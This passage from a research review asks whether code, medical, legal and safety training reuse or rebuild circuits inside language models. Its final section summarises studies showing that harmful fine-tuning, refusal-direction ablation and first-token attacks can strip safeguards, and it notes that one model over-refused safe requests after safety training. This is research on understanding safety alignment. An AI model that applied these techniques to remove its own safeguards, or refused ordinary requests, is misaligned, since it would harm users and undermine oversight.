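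The similarity scores would be more convincing with a baseline from unrelated programs, similar to the one Wu and colleagues used for natural languages. Activations in the middle layers might be similar for almost any two programs. The comparison also included no ordinary text, so the concept layers could represent algorithms in a form that the model never uses for prose.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, asked whether such findings carry over from one model to another. The study covers 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports, in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each construct, Wilam found the set A of neurons that were active on every prompt containing it. A second set, B, consisted of neurons that were active when the same keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. The main measure is

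concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

where A \ B is the part of A that isn't in B. If 1,000 neurons respond to `for` loops and 900 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the fraction is 0.1.

The design separates three influences:

- **Task:** the two models largely agreed on which constructs had the highest concept fractions, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
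- **Language:** the average fraction was two to three times higher for Rust than for Python in both models.
- **Model:** the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the prompt used.

The last result shows that a layer range found in one code model may not apply to another. Because it covers only two models, it can't show whether the training data, the architecture or chance caused the difference.

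The same measure gives a rough comparison between code and ordinary words. The average fraction for Python was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.10 in DeepSeek, so on average at least 90% of the neurons that responded to a Python construct also responded to its keyword outside that role. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it appears, because nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers counted as active, which made much of the overlap inevitable. The comments and strings used for comparison were also parts of programs rather than ordinary prose.

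Wilam tested the effect of ablating the construct-specific neurons only in Qwen and only in Python. Four constructs gave clear results, two were marginal, and `break` failed the test. Even the clear effects were small. For `import`, ablation reduced the probability of the target token by only about 5% more when the keyword was in its proper role than when it wasn't.

### A circuit before and after arithmetic training

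These studies compare finished models. Prakash and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a circuit before and after training on structured data, although the data were arithmetic rather than code.

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Goat and FLoat were both trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all its weights. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared. Each test prompt described seven boxes with one object in each, and the model had to name the object in a given box, so guessing among the objects would give 14% accuracy.

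The researchers tested Llama's 72-head circuit in each model by replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output. They left the MLP blocks unchanged.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
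| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Equally large random sets of heads scored at most 1%. The old circuit therefore still worked after the arithmetic training, and it performed better than before. It accounts for 6 or 7 points of the 16-point improvement, and the tuned models needed other heads for the rest.

The researchers then searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately. Each circuit had 175 heads and came within a percentage point of its full model's accuracy. The heads formed the same four groups as in Llama, and the groups whose function the researchers could identify did the same jobs. Training therefore extended the old circuit, which remained in place while more heads joined it. If training had built a separate circuit, the new heads should be able to find the object without the old ones. Switching off the original 72 heads in Goat would test this.

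Prakash and colleagues say the larger circuits approximately contain the old one, which is fair but generous. In each tuned model, 54 of the original 72 heads appeared in the same group as before. Most of the other 18 had belonged to the last group, which retrieves the object's name. In Goat, five of those had moved to the group that passes on the object's location, so they seem to have changed roles.

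The training also added less than the growth from 72 to 175 heads implies. The researchers began with 90 candidate heads for Llama and 200 for each tuned model, then removed those that contributed little, so Llama's circuit could not have reached 175. When they ran Goat's 175-head circuit in the original Llama, it scored 77%, higher than both the 72 heads and the whole model. Many of the apparently new heads could evidently help before the arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the circuit beats the whole model because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

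Copying the outputs of the last group of heads from a tuned model into Llama raised Llama to the tuned model's full accuracy. This is further evidence that the models are compatible, because Llama's remaining layers can use the signals that the tuned heads produce. But it doesn't show that the improvement arose in the last group, because that group's output also reflects any improvement in the groups before it.

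### Code training and changing boxes

In Prakash and colleagues' prompts, nothing moves from one box to another. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) used a harder task in which up to 12 operations add, remove or move objects. When at least one operation affected the box in question, arithmetic training raised accuracy only from 4.3% in Llama-7B to 5.9% in FLoat, and neither model beat a random baseline. When no operation affected it, the training lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 89.3%. The extended circuit apparently helped a model look up a fact in some prompts, but did not help it update that fact.

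Training on code had a much clearer effect. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama consistently beat the matching Llama 2 models when the contents of a box had changed, and DeepSeek-Coder also beat its base model. The gains were small for Code Llama 7B and CodeGemma. Model size and the amount of code may each explain part of this difference. DeepSeek-Coder's further training used 2 trillion tokens, four times as many as Code Llama's.

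Kim and colleagues suggest that keeping track of variables in code gives a stronger training signal than prose does. The test prompts were in English, so if the models had learned this skill in circuits that only code could activate, it wouldn't have helped them track what was in each box. But the researchers measured behaviour rather than circuits, and the code models had also trained on far more data than their base models. Another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text might also have improved entity tracking.

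### Which language tasks improve, and which get worse?

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, controlled for the amount of training data. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of English web text and code. In one set of experiments, every model saw 132 billion tokens in total, of which between 0% and 90% were code. In the other, every model saw 132 billion tokens of English plus up to the same amount of code. They also trained models on equally large amounts of English alone.

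In one test, models had to convert sentences into logical expressions. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the expression must identify the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The hardest examples put familiar phrases in positions that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

On a version of this test with simpler expressions, the trend line for accuracy on the hardest examples rose from about 16% without code to 24% when code made up half the training data. When the models were trained on the same total amount of data but all of it was English text, the trend line fell slightly, to about 15%. The share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the improvement with code didn't come only from closing brackets correctly. The models had become better at assigning words to their roles, which resembles assigning values to the arguments of a function.

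Training on code also improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When the total amount of data was fixed, performance peaked at 40% to 50% code. Beyond that, the loss of English text probably outweighed the benefit.

Several other abilities got worse as the share of code increased:

- turning active English sentences into passive ones
- identifying the shared meaning of word parts, such as "pyr" in "pyre" and "pyrotechnics"
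- working out what a speaker implies
- answering questions about general knowledge

Passive sentences also require a model to rearrange familiar parts in new ways, so if code had taught a general skill for combining parts, it should have helped with them too. It did not, and the benefit seems to depend on the output having a formal structure.

The losses also appeared when the amount of English stayed fixed, so a lack of English text can't be the only cause. Code and prose might use some of the same weights but change them in different directions during training, or a small model might lack the capacity to learn both well. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller proportion of English weakens the model's tendency to learn linguistic patterns.

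With the total amount of data held constant, training on more code had no significant average effect across a broad set of multiple-choice tasks, but it significantly widened the spread of effects and raised their upper quartile. The models learned code and prose together, so these results can't show how training on code changes circuits already formed by training on prose.

### The missing comparison

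None of these studies traces a circuit in one model before and after training on code. Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B would be a suitable pair, because code training clearly improved entity tracking at that size. Researchers could find the circuit that Llama 2 uses to track an object moved between boxes, then test it in Code Llama on the same English prompts and on Python programs that give variables new values. Running only the heads from that circuit would show how much of Code Llama's tracking they still account for, and switching them off would show whether the model also needs them for Python. Any search for new heads should start with the same number of candidate heads in both models.

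The experiment would also need a copy of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. If the same new heads joined the circuit in that model, the change would more likely come from longer training than from code.

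## What does training on medical, legal or financial text change inside a model?

When an English language model starts training on hospital records, it already has the grammar and most of the words. It lacks facts (which drug treats which disease), terms such as "adenocarcinoma", and formats such as the discharge summary. Because the records mostly add information, the first and last layers have less to learn than they would with a new language.

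When a model learns a new domain, reuse, extension and parallel machinery differ in how the model retrieves what it learned. Suppose training teaches a model that an imaginary drug, Velorin, treats gout. Some weights must change to store this fact in all three cases. If the model reuses its circuits, the attention heads that fetch "France" for "Paris" also fetch "gout" for "Velorin". If it extends them, it adds a step that ordinary text rarely needs, such as matching a blood value to its normal range. If it builds parallel machinery, a second set of heads retrieves facts about drugs but not about cities.

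### How new facts enter a circuit

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, traced this process in four models with at most 1.3 billion parameters: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. The researchers wrote biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. One person in five was a real celebrity with made-up details, and the rest were fictional. Some people appeared once and others up to 27 times. The models made between 7 and 25 passes through the corpus of 10 million tokens.

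The researchers used EAP-IG during training to find the circuits that complete sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll works for the company of". They kept enough edges to preserve over 70% of the model's performance, which in GPT-2 Small meant 8,000 of 32,491 edges, or about a quarter.

The models learned the made-up facts about celebrities faster than those about fictional people. This fits reuse, because a model that already represents a person only has to attach a new detail to that representation. But the fictional people's names were random combinations of first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so many were similar. The models may have learned the celebrities' details faster partly because their names were easier to tell apart.

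Ou and colleagues tracked how the circuits changed by calculating the entropy of importance across each circuit's edges, which is lower when a few edges dominate. Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. They call the two phases formation and optimisation. During formation in the GPT-2 models, "mover heads", which carry information from the person's name to the end of the sentence, appeared in the middle and later layers. During optimisation, the circuit's structure changed little but its performance improved. The researchers infer that the early layers were by then storing richer information about each person. On this account, a model first develops a way to retrieve the facts and then gets better at storing them.

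Researchers tested whether the new structure mattered by running the set of edges from one stage of GPT-2 Small's training with the weights from other stages. Even the edges from the start of training performed better once optimisation began, but edge sets from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better, on average, than earlier ones. The old connections could evidently handle some of the new facts, and the new connections improved performance further, which looks like an extension of the existing circuit.

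The appearance of mover heads is weaker evidence of new mechanisms. A head counts as a mover if the person's name contributes over ten times as much as the relation words to the head's effect on the answer. Heads that already retrieve facts about real people might fail this test on fictional people until the model has stored something about them. Tracing the circuits for facts that GPT-2 could recall from the start would show whether they use the same heads.

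There is better evidence that the new facts share a circuit with one another. Circuits found using people who appeared only once worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits found using the frequently mentioned people themselves. Both kinds did poorly on rarely mentioned people. The model seems to retrieve rare and common facts the same way but store the rare ones less well.

When the researchers trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies, more than 60% of the edges in its circuits changed. If this means that 60% of the 8,000 edges were new, the old and new circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for random sets of that size. Some of this difference may come from the extraction method, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.39 between repeated extractions of the same circuit in a Pythia model. The learning rate for GPT-2 was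 25 times that for TinyLlama, so the other models might have changed less. Replaying some of the old biographies reactivated parts of the old circuits and reduced forgetting.

### Learning and forgetting concepts

A medical model also has to learn concepts, each of which involves many facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 1,000 ordinary concepts, such as "dog" and "love", with invented words. A model might learn, for example, that something with an unfamiliar name has four legs and can run. The researchers trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then on unrelated biographies to make the models forget the facts. The main results are from GPT-2 Large.

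They measured learning and forgetting by the raw score of the right answer:

learning = s₁ − s₀

forgetting = s₁ − s₂

Here s₀ is the score at the start, s₁ the score after training on the concepts and s₂ the score after training on the biographies. Concepts with denser circuits, which use more of the possible connections between their components, tended to be both learned more (a rank correlation of 0.45) and forgotten more (0.46). Yao and colleagues see a trade-off between learning a concept strongly and keeping it. But s₁ appears in both formulas, so anything that raises it, including chance, increases both learning and forgetting, which may be why the two correlations are so similar.

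Circuit density seems somewhat useful for choosing which old concepts to replay during further training. In a test with recent real-world facts, GPT-2 Large retained 1.9% of the facts after further training without replay. Replaying a random 1% of the old concepts raised retention to 11.8%, and replaying the 1% with the densest circuits raised it to 22.5%.

The results on interference are more relevant to medicine, where many drugs and diseases resemble one another. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5% when it learned a concept together with its 100 most closely related concepts, and 75.9% when it learned the concept with the 100 least related. The difference was smaller in newer models (78.1% and 88.9% in Llama 3.1 8B), and it remained when the concepts had no words in common. Circuits for related concepts also shared more edges. This suggests that the model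 puts similar concepts into overlapping circuits, where they interfere with one another.

Earlier learning can also help later learning. Teaching GPT-2 Large about categories before synonyms and opposites raised its score on synonyms and opposites by 64%, compared with training it on biographies first. Across 20 such pairs of knowledge types, the more the first type helped, the less the resulting circuit resembled the one that formed after biographies (a rank correlation of −0.76). The model apparently builds later knowledge on what it learned earlier. A more direct test of reuse would compare the original circuit for "dog" with the circuit for an invented word that has the same properties.

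Neither study is a full medical or legal adaptation. Both used facts in template sentences, and their circuits only have to recall one fact, whereas a diagnosis requires combining several. Both also used very little text. *MedLLM* (2026) puts the training corpus of Meditron, an open medical model, at 48.1 billion tokens, nearly 5,000 times as much as Ou and colleagues used.

### Giving a domain its own layers

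Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, trained models on large collections of medical or mathematical text and added new layers for the domain. They first measured how much each existing layer matters for general text in English and Chinese:

importance of a layer = loss when the model skips it − normal loss

In the Qwen3 models, the early layers mattered most and importance declined towards the output. ADEPT copies the least important layers and trains the copies. Each copy's output matrices start at zero, so at first the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

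Within each copy, parts that matter more for general text learn more slowly:

learning rate = 2 × (1 − importance) × base rate

Here, each part of the layer has its own importance. A part with an importance of 0.9 learns at 0.2 times the base rate, and one with an importance of 0.1 learns at 1.8 times the base rate.

The table shows accuracy on exam questions for the original model, the model after ordinary training of all weights on medical text, and the model after ADEPT, in that order.

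| Model | Medical, English | Medical, Chinese (average of two tests) | General knowledge, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4 / 48.5 / 50.8% | 66.4 / 65.1 / 68.7% | 62.6 / 59.4 / 62.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 / 62.8 / 64.5% | 80.7 / 79.1 / 82.2% | 73.2 / 69.5 / 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 / 67.2 / 69.2% | 84.1 / 86.5 / 87.8% | 76.9 / 74.1 / 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.9 / 59.2 / 61.2% | 41.0 / 64.1 / 64.4% | 65.3 / 59.2 / 65.2% |

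Ordinary training hardly helped the two smaller Qwen models with medicine, and it lowered general knowledge in every model. Llama gained 23 points on the Chinese medical tests but almost nothing on the English one. Its score on a general Chinese exam rose by less than a point, so better Chinese alone can't explain the gain. Llama may have learned new medical facts in Chinese, or learned to retrieve in Chinese what it already knew in English. The second explanation is plausible because Sun and colleagues describe a model that knew a fact but failed to retrieve it in Italian.

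ADEPT is designed to extend the existing model. The model stores what it learns in copied layers, which take their input from old layers and pass their output to other old layers, so they can't form an independent medical model.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues also compared activations for medical and general text in the layer of Qwen3-8B that mattered least for general text. The two sets of activations overlapped heavily in the original model, and still did after the researchers trained the existing layer without copying it. The two sets were clearly separate in the copied layer. A layer that learns from medical text may naturally respond differently to it, so this separation doesn't show that the copy duplicates an old function. The result for the existing layer is more relevant to ordinary continued pretraining, which adds no layers. It suggests that a model keeps processing medical and general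 text in much the same way in that layer.

Adding layers seemed to help. When the researchers trained Llama's selected layers without copying them, its average on the Chinese medical tests was 56.8%, compared with 64.4% for ADEPT, and its general knowledge score fell to 57.9%. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are identical to the low-rank update results in the main comparison, so one set is probably wrong.

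Ordinary training substantially changed the model's predictions for 5.61% of tokens in medical text, and ADEPT did so for 2.18%, mostly medical terms such as "diagnosis". This fits the idea that most of the model's existing processing remains useful. But much of any medical text is ordinary words, which would be easy to predict whichever circuits the model used.

### How far do representations move?

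If medical training mainly adds facts, it may not change much about how a model represents text. Two studies measured how much these representations change in encoders, which read text in both directions and learn by filling in masked words. Both used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same texts in their activations. A score of 1 means the arrangements have the same structure.

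Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained encoders on 10 to 50 billion tokens of French or English biomedical text. Some models filled in masked words throughout, while others spent most of their training predicting the next word and then returned to masked words. The temporary switch to next-word prediction raised the smaller French model's average score on eight tasks from 58.9 to 61.6.

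The detour also left lasting changes in the first eight layers, where models trained with and without it differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked-word models started from different random seeds. Freezing these layers during the detour lowered the score to 59.3, while freezing seven middle layers lowered it only to 61.2.

The models with and without the detour trained on the same medical text, so the difference between them comes from the training task and doesn't show that medical knowledge goes into the early layers. Next-word prediction gives the model something to learn at every token, whereas masked-word training did so at only 15% to 30% of them. A chatbot already learns by predicting the next word, so training one on medical text wouldn't involve this change of task.

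Both kinds of training changed the representations heavily in the middle and late layers. But in those layers, the two kinds differed from each other about as much as two masked-word runs with different random seeds did. The CKA similarity between those two runs, averaged over all layers, was only about 0.50. Much of the change in a model's representations may therefore be due to chance, so the size of the change is a poor measure of how much new circuitry training has formed.

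In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) trained a Finnish encoder on pathology reports and on public texts from seven domains. The loss fell sharply on pathology reports and laws but hardly fell on news articles, which the model had already seen in its original training. The representations changed most for film subtitles and least for laws.

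The model therefore learned to predict legal text much better with little change in its representation of that text. This is consistent with reuse of existing circuits, perhaps because laws repeat many fixed phrases. But the legal dataset was smaller and allowed only 795 training steps, compared with 3,225 for subtitles, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also measured only a summary vector at the start of each text, and they note that such vectors often capture meaning poorly.

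The more the loss fell during training, the more the model tended to improve at classifying texts from the same domain. Luisto and colleagues treat this only as a hypothesis, because they compared 91 training signals with 129 measures of improvement across nine datasets. Among nearly 12,000 correlations, some would be strong by chance. They had no classification labels for the pathology reports, so it is unclear whether the training made the model more useful for medicine.

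### Do medical models beat the models they came from?

Until recently, training a language model further on medical text usually didn't make it better at answering medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their own base models on medical questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. The medical model did better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%, and the rest were statistical ties.

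*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison that covers ten medical models and adds questions about patients' notes. On these questions, the medical model did better than its base model in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%.

Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately and testing whether the differences were statistically significant. When they fine-tuned both models in each pair on training questions for the test, medical pretraining added an average of 1.6 percentage points on medical knowledge but gave no significant benefit on patients' notes. Most of the medical models had trained on research articles, which look very different from a doctor's notes. Developers had often reported larger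 gains, partly because they used the same prompt for both models or compared their model with unrelated ones.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found gains on most datasets. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models, respectively, in relative terms. But Qwen3-8B, which had no special medical training, had the best average in that comparison. Developers of recent medical models often combine several kinds of training, so these results don't show how much of the gains came from continued pretraining.

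### Law and finance

In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for Taiwanese law on about 107 billion tokens. Taiwanese legal texts made up 56 billion of these, and German legal texts, included because German law influenced Taiwan's, made up 41 billion. The total is about 13 tokens per parameter, which is enough text to build new circuits.

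Legal pretraining and instruction tuning brought small benefits. The better of two versions answered 28.6% of four-option bar exam questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for the original model, which is about what guessing would give. Accuracy stayed at 33.5% on questions from a law journal and rose from 51.4% to 53.1% on predicting the conclusions of legal symposia.

The standard instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which comes from the same base model but had no special legal training, scored 38.8% on the bar exam. The legal model may therefore be weak at taking exams rather than lacking knowledge of the law. Tuning another model, Mistral NeMo, on legal tasks alone with low-rank updates raised its bar exam score from 27.2% to 37.8% but lowered its essay score from 74.3 to 62.0. The same tuning slightly lowered Llama's exam score. Instruction tuning affects these results so much that little can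 be learned from them about what the legal texts added.

*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings. The loss on other filings fell, mostly within the first 200 million tokens. The loss on Wikipedia text varied by only about 0.01, so the models showed almost no measurable forgetting.

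Ponnock attributes the modest, early gains to the regular language of company filings, which is easy to learn. Llama's original training data may also have included similar filings, since they are public. The study didn't test the models on financial tasks, so it is unclear whether the lower loss reflects useful financial knowledge or only familiarity with standard phrases.

### What a small gain can mean

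A small gain may mean that the model already knew the material. The clearest case is the Finnish news articles, which the model had certainly seen before. Further training on them hardly changed its loss or its ability to classify them. Llama's large gain on the Chinese medical tests also fits this explanation, since it started far behind Qwen. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) notes that the effect of further training depends heavily on the quality of the text and how well it fits what the model knows.

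Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that their detour helped less in English because the English model had probably already seen biomedical text. But ordinary masked-word training on 10 billion tokens raised the smaller models' average scores about as much in English (2.4 points) as in French (2.2 points). The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it gives little sign that prior knowledge reduced the benefit of medical text itself.

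The model may also have learned facts that it can't use in the test. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised biographies almost perfectly but could answer almost no questions about people when it hadn't practised questions about them. Varying how the biographies presented the facts greatly improved its answers. So a legal model that does badly on an exam could still have stored a lot of law. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model can only recall from facts that it can use to infer others. Facts were more likely to support such inferences after fine-tuning if researchers could read them from the model's activations with a simple linear method beforehand.

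A gain can also be small because training improves some abilities while damaging others. Full training on medical text reduced general knowledge in all four models in the *ADEPT* study, and that loss could offset new medical knowledge on questions that require both.

The size of a performance gain is therefore weak evidence of whether a model built new circuits. A model could learn thousands of drug names by storing them for its existing retrieval heads to use, which would greatly improve its scores with almost no new circuits. It could also reorganise its circuits without improving. Tigges and colleagues found that heads changed roles during pretraining while performance stayed level.

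Private hospital records would make a better test because the base model can't have seen them. Researchers could find the circuit the model uses to recall well-known medical facts, train the model on the records, and then test whether the same circuit, with its updated weights, retrieves the new facts. If it does, the model mainly needed to store new information. If it fails on the new facts but still works on the old ones, training probably added retrieval circuitry as well.

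## What does this evidence say about how deep safety training goes?

Safety training is the part of a model's training that is meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests, writing abuse or acting against its users. Most of it comes after pretraining. The research on new languages suggests an argument about how much it changes inside the model:

1. Training on billions of tokens of a new language leaves much of the middle of the network usable as it was.
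2. Safety training uses far less data.
3. Training on far less data changes a model's mechanisms less.
4. So safety training probably adjusts existing mechanisms and does not rebuild them.

A safety dataset of 10,000 examples, each 500 tokens long, would contain 5 million tokens. A language corpus of 4.7 billion tokens is 940 times as large.

The conclusion is about how much of the machinery is new. Researchers also call safety training "shallow" when it affects only the first few words of a reply, or when it works only in situations that resemble the training data. Either could be true of a model whether its safety circuits were old or new.

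### Does less data mean less change?

Layer reversion gives reasonable support for the first step, since Ahuja and Blevins's Gemma model kept most of its perplexity improvement after six middle layers were restored to their original weights. But training can damage a model's abilities even when its original layers remain usable, as the collapse of Llama 2's in-context learning during Basque-only training shows.

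The second step usually holds for examples that developers prepare in advance, but it is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts and there is no fixed corpus to count.

The third step is the weakest, because a small amount of data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of test requests the model answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates.

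Even so, the change in mechanism was probably small. The learning rate was 0.00002, so with a typical optimizer such as Adam, six updates would have moved each weight by roughly 0.00012. Changes this small are unlikely to build a new circuit. More likely, the model could already write such answers and safety training had only kept it from doing so. The number and size of the updates are therefore a better guide than the number of tokens to how much the training could have rebuilt.

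The same data can also affect models differently. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), training on close to 4,000 safety examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate on safe requests above 20%, while the other models' rates stayed fairly stable.

Safety training often has a different objective from language training, too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

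loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training halves the probability of the rejected reply and doesn't change that of the other, the term in square brackets rises from 0 to 0.69 and the loss falls. The model only has to change its preference between two replies that it may already be able to write, whereas training on Basque requires it to write sentences it couldn't write before.

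Learning to refuse differs from learning a language because the model must choose between behaviours rather than express familiar content in a new form. This weakens the analogy but makes the conclusion more plausible. Qi and colleagues took the base Llama 2 7B model, which had no safety training, and forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and in the base Gemma 7B model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to make them start one. However, the test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the base models could tell which requests to refuse.

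### A refusal direction shared between languages

If safety training adjusts a mechanism that all languages use, its effects should appear in all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this with harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. For each language, they calculated a refusal direction in the residual stream:

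r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They then removed this direction while the model processed a request:

h ← h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. The operation deletes whatever part of the activation h lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

Before the intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with less than 8% of the harmful requests in 13 of the languages. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more across these languages. Results were similar in a Llama and a Qwen model. When the English direction was added instead, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

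This is strong evidence that the finished models refuse in much the same way in every language they refuse in. It is weaker evidence about what safety training changed, because the researchers didn't look for the direction in the models before that training. The developers may also have used safety examples in several languages, so the sharing may not come from English examples alone.

Safeguards are still weaker in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a step before refusal, where harmful and harmless requests form less distinct clusters outside English. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22. But the model refused nearly all harmful requests in German, and it seldom refused them in another language that scored 0.32.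 So poor separation, at least as this score measures it, can't fully explain the weaker safeguards.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages, all of which have little text available for training. In two of them, the model complied with most harmful requests from the start, so removing a direction could raise compliance only slightly. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

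effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

If compliance rises from 80% to 95%, the effect is 0.75. Removing the English direction had a large effect in all three languages. The directions calculated from the two poorly protected languages had no clear effect in either one.

Ivanova concludes that such directions don't work reliably anywhere, which seems slightly too strong because one of them raised compliance in the third, better-protected language from 25% to 72%, an effect of 0.63. The failures also don't point to a separate refusal mechanism. If a model seldom refuses in a language, its activations on harmful and harmless requests will differ little in refusal. Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in both poorly protected languages, so the shared mechanism could still work there when activated.

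A model that learns Basque by connecting Basque words to existing concepts might therefore gain a way to refuse in Basque without any Basque safety data. It would also have to recognise a harmful request in Basque, which may require knowing the language better than Wang and colleagues can assume in their method.

### Detoxification in English carries over

The clearest comparison of models before and after training concerns toxic text rather than refusal. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations for each prompt.

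In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The smaller fall may be due to the training method, because the researchers trained the larger models with low-rank updates, which changed less than 2% of the trainable parameters.

They also looked for the cause inside the model. Toxic prompts in several languages activated certain MLP neurons, which promoted toxic words in several languages. These neurons were less active after the English training. The training had weakened an existing mechanism shared by many languages, which is the kind of adjustment the argument predicts. Transfer was also better for languages in which the model could more accurately match sentences with their English translations.

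But mGPT's continuations also became less fluent, as their perplexity, measured by another model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages. Avoiding toxic words may transfer more easily because a few neurons can promote such words directly, while a model has to work out the purpose of a request before refusing it.

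*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) applies the same idea to refusal. It identifies safety pathways that several languages share and targets them with further training. In its examples, the original model gave unsafe answers in less well-supported languages, and the trained model refused. The rate of refusing harmless requests stayed close to the original. A small change to a shared mechanism can evidently affect many languages at once.

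Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied training meant to erase dangerous knowledge by comparing individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models. Most of the erasure methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In a case study of models that researchers had deliberately given hidden or harmful behaviours, they also describe fine-tuning as reusing neuron functions from pretraining. Those models are a useful test of the method, but ordinary safety training may work differently.

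### The first few words of a reply

Qi and colleagues measured how far safety training changes a model's predictions at each point in a harmful answer. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model:

D = Σ p_trained(token) · log( p_trained(token) / p_base(token) )

The sum covers every token the model could write next, and D is zero if both models make the same predictions. In Llama and Gemma, D was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained models mostly continued it as the base models would have.

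The training method helps to explain this pattern. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the first half of a harmful answer itself, so reinforcement learning can rarely penalise the second half.

This result shows where in a reply the behaviour changes, not which layers training altered. Every layer helps to compute the first token of a reply, so training could change that token by altering any of them. The result is also weak evidence about how much new circuitry was involved.

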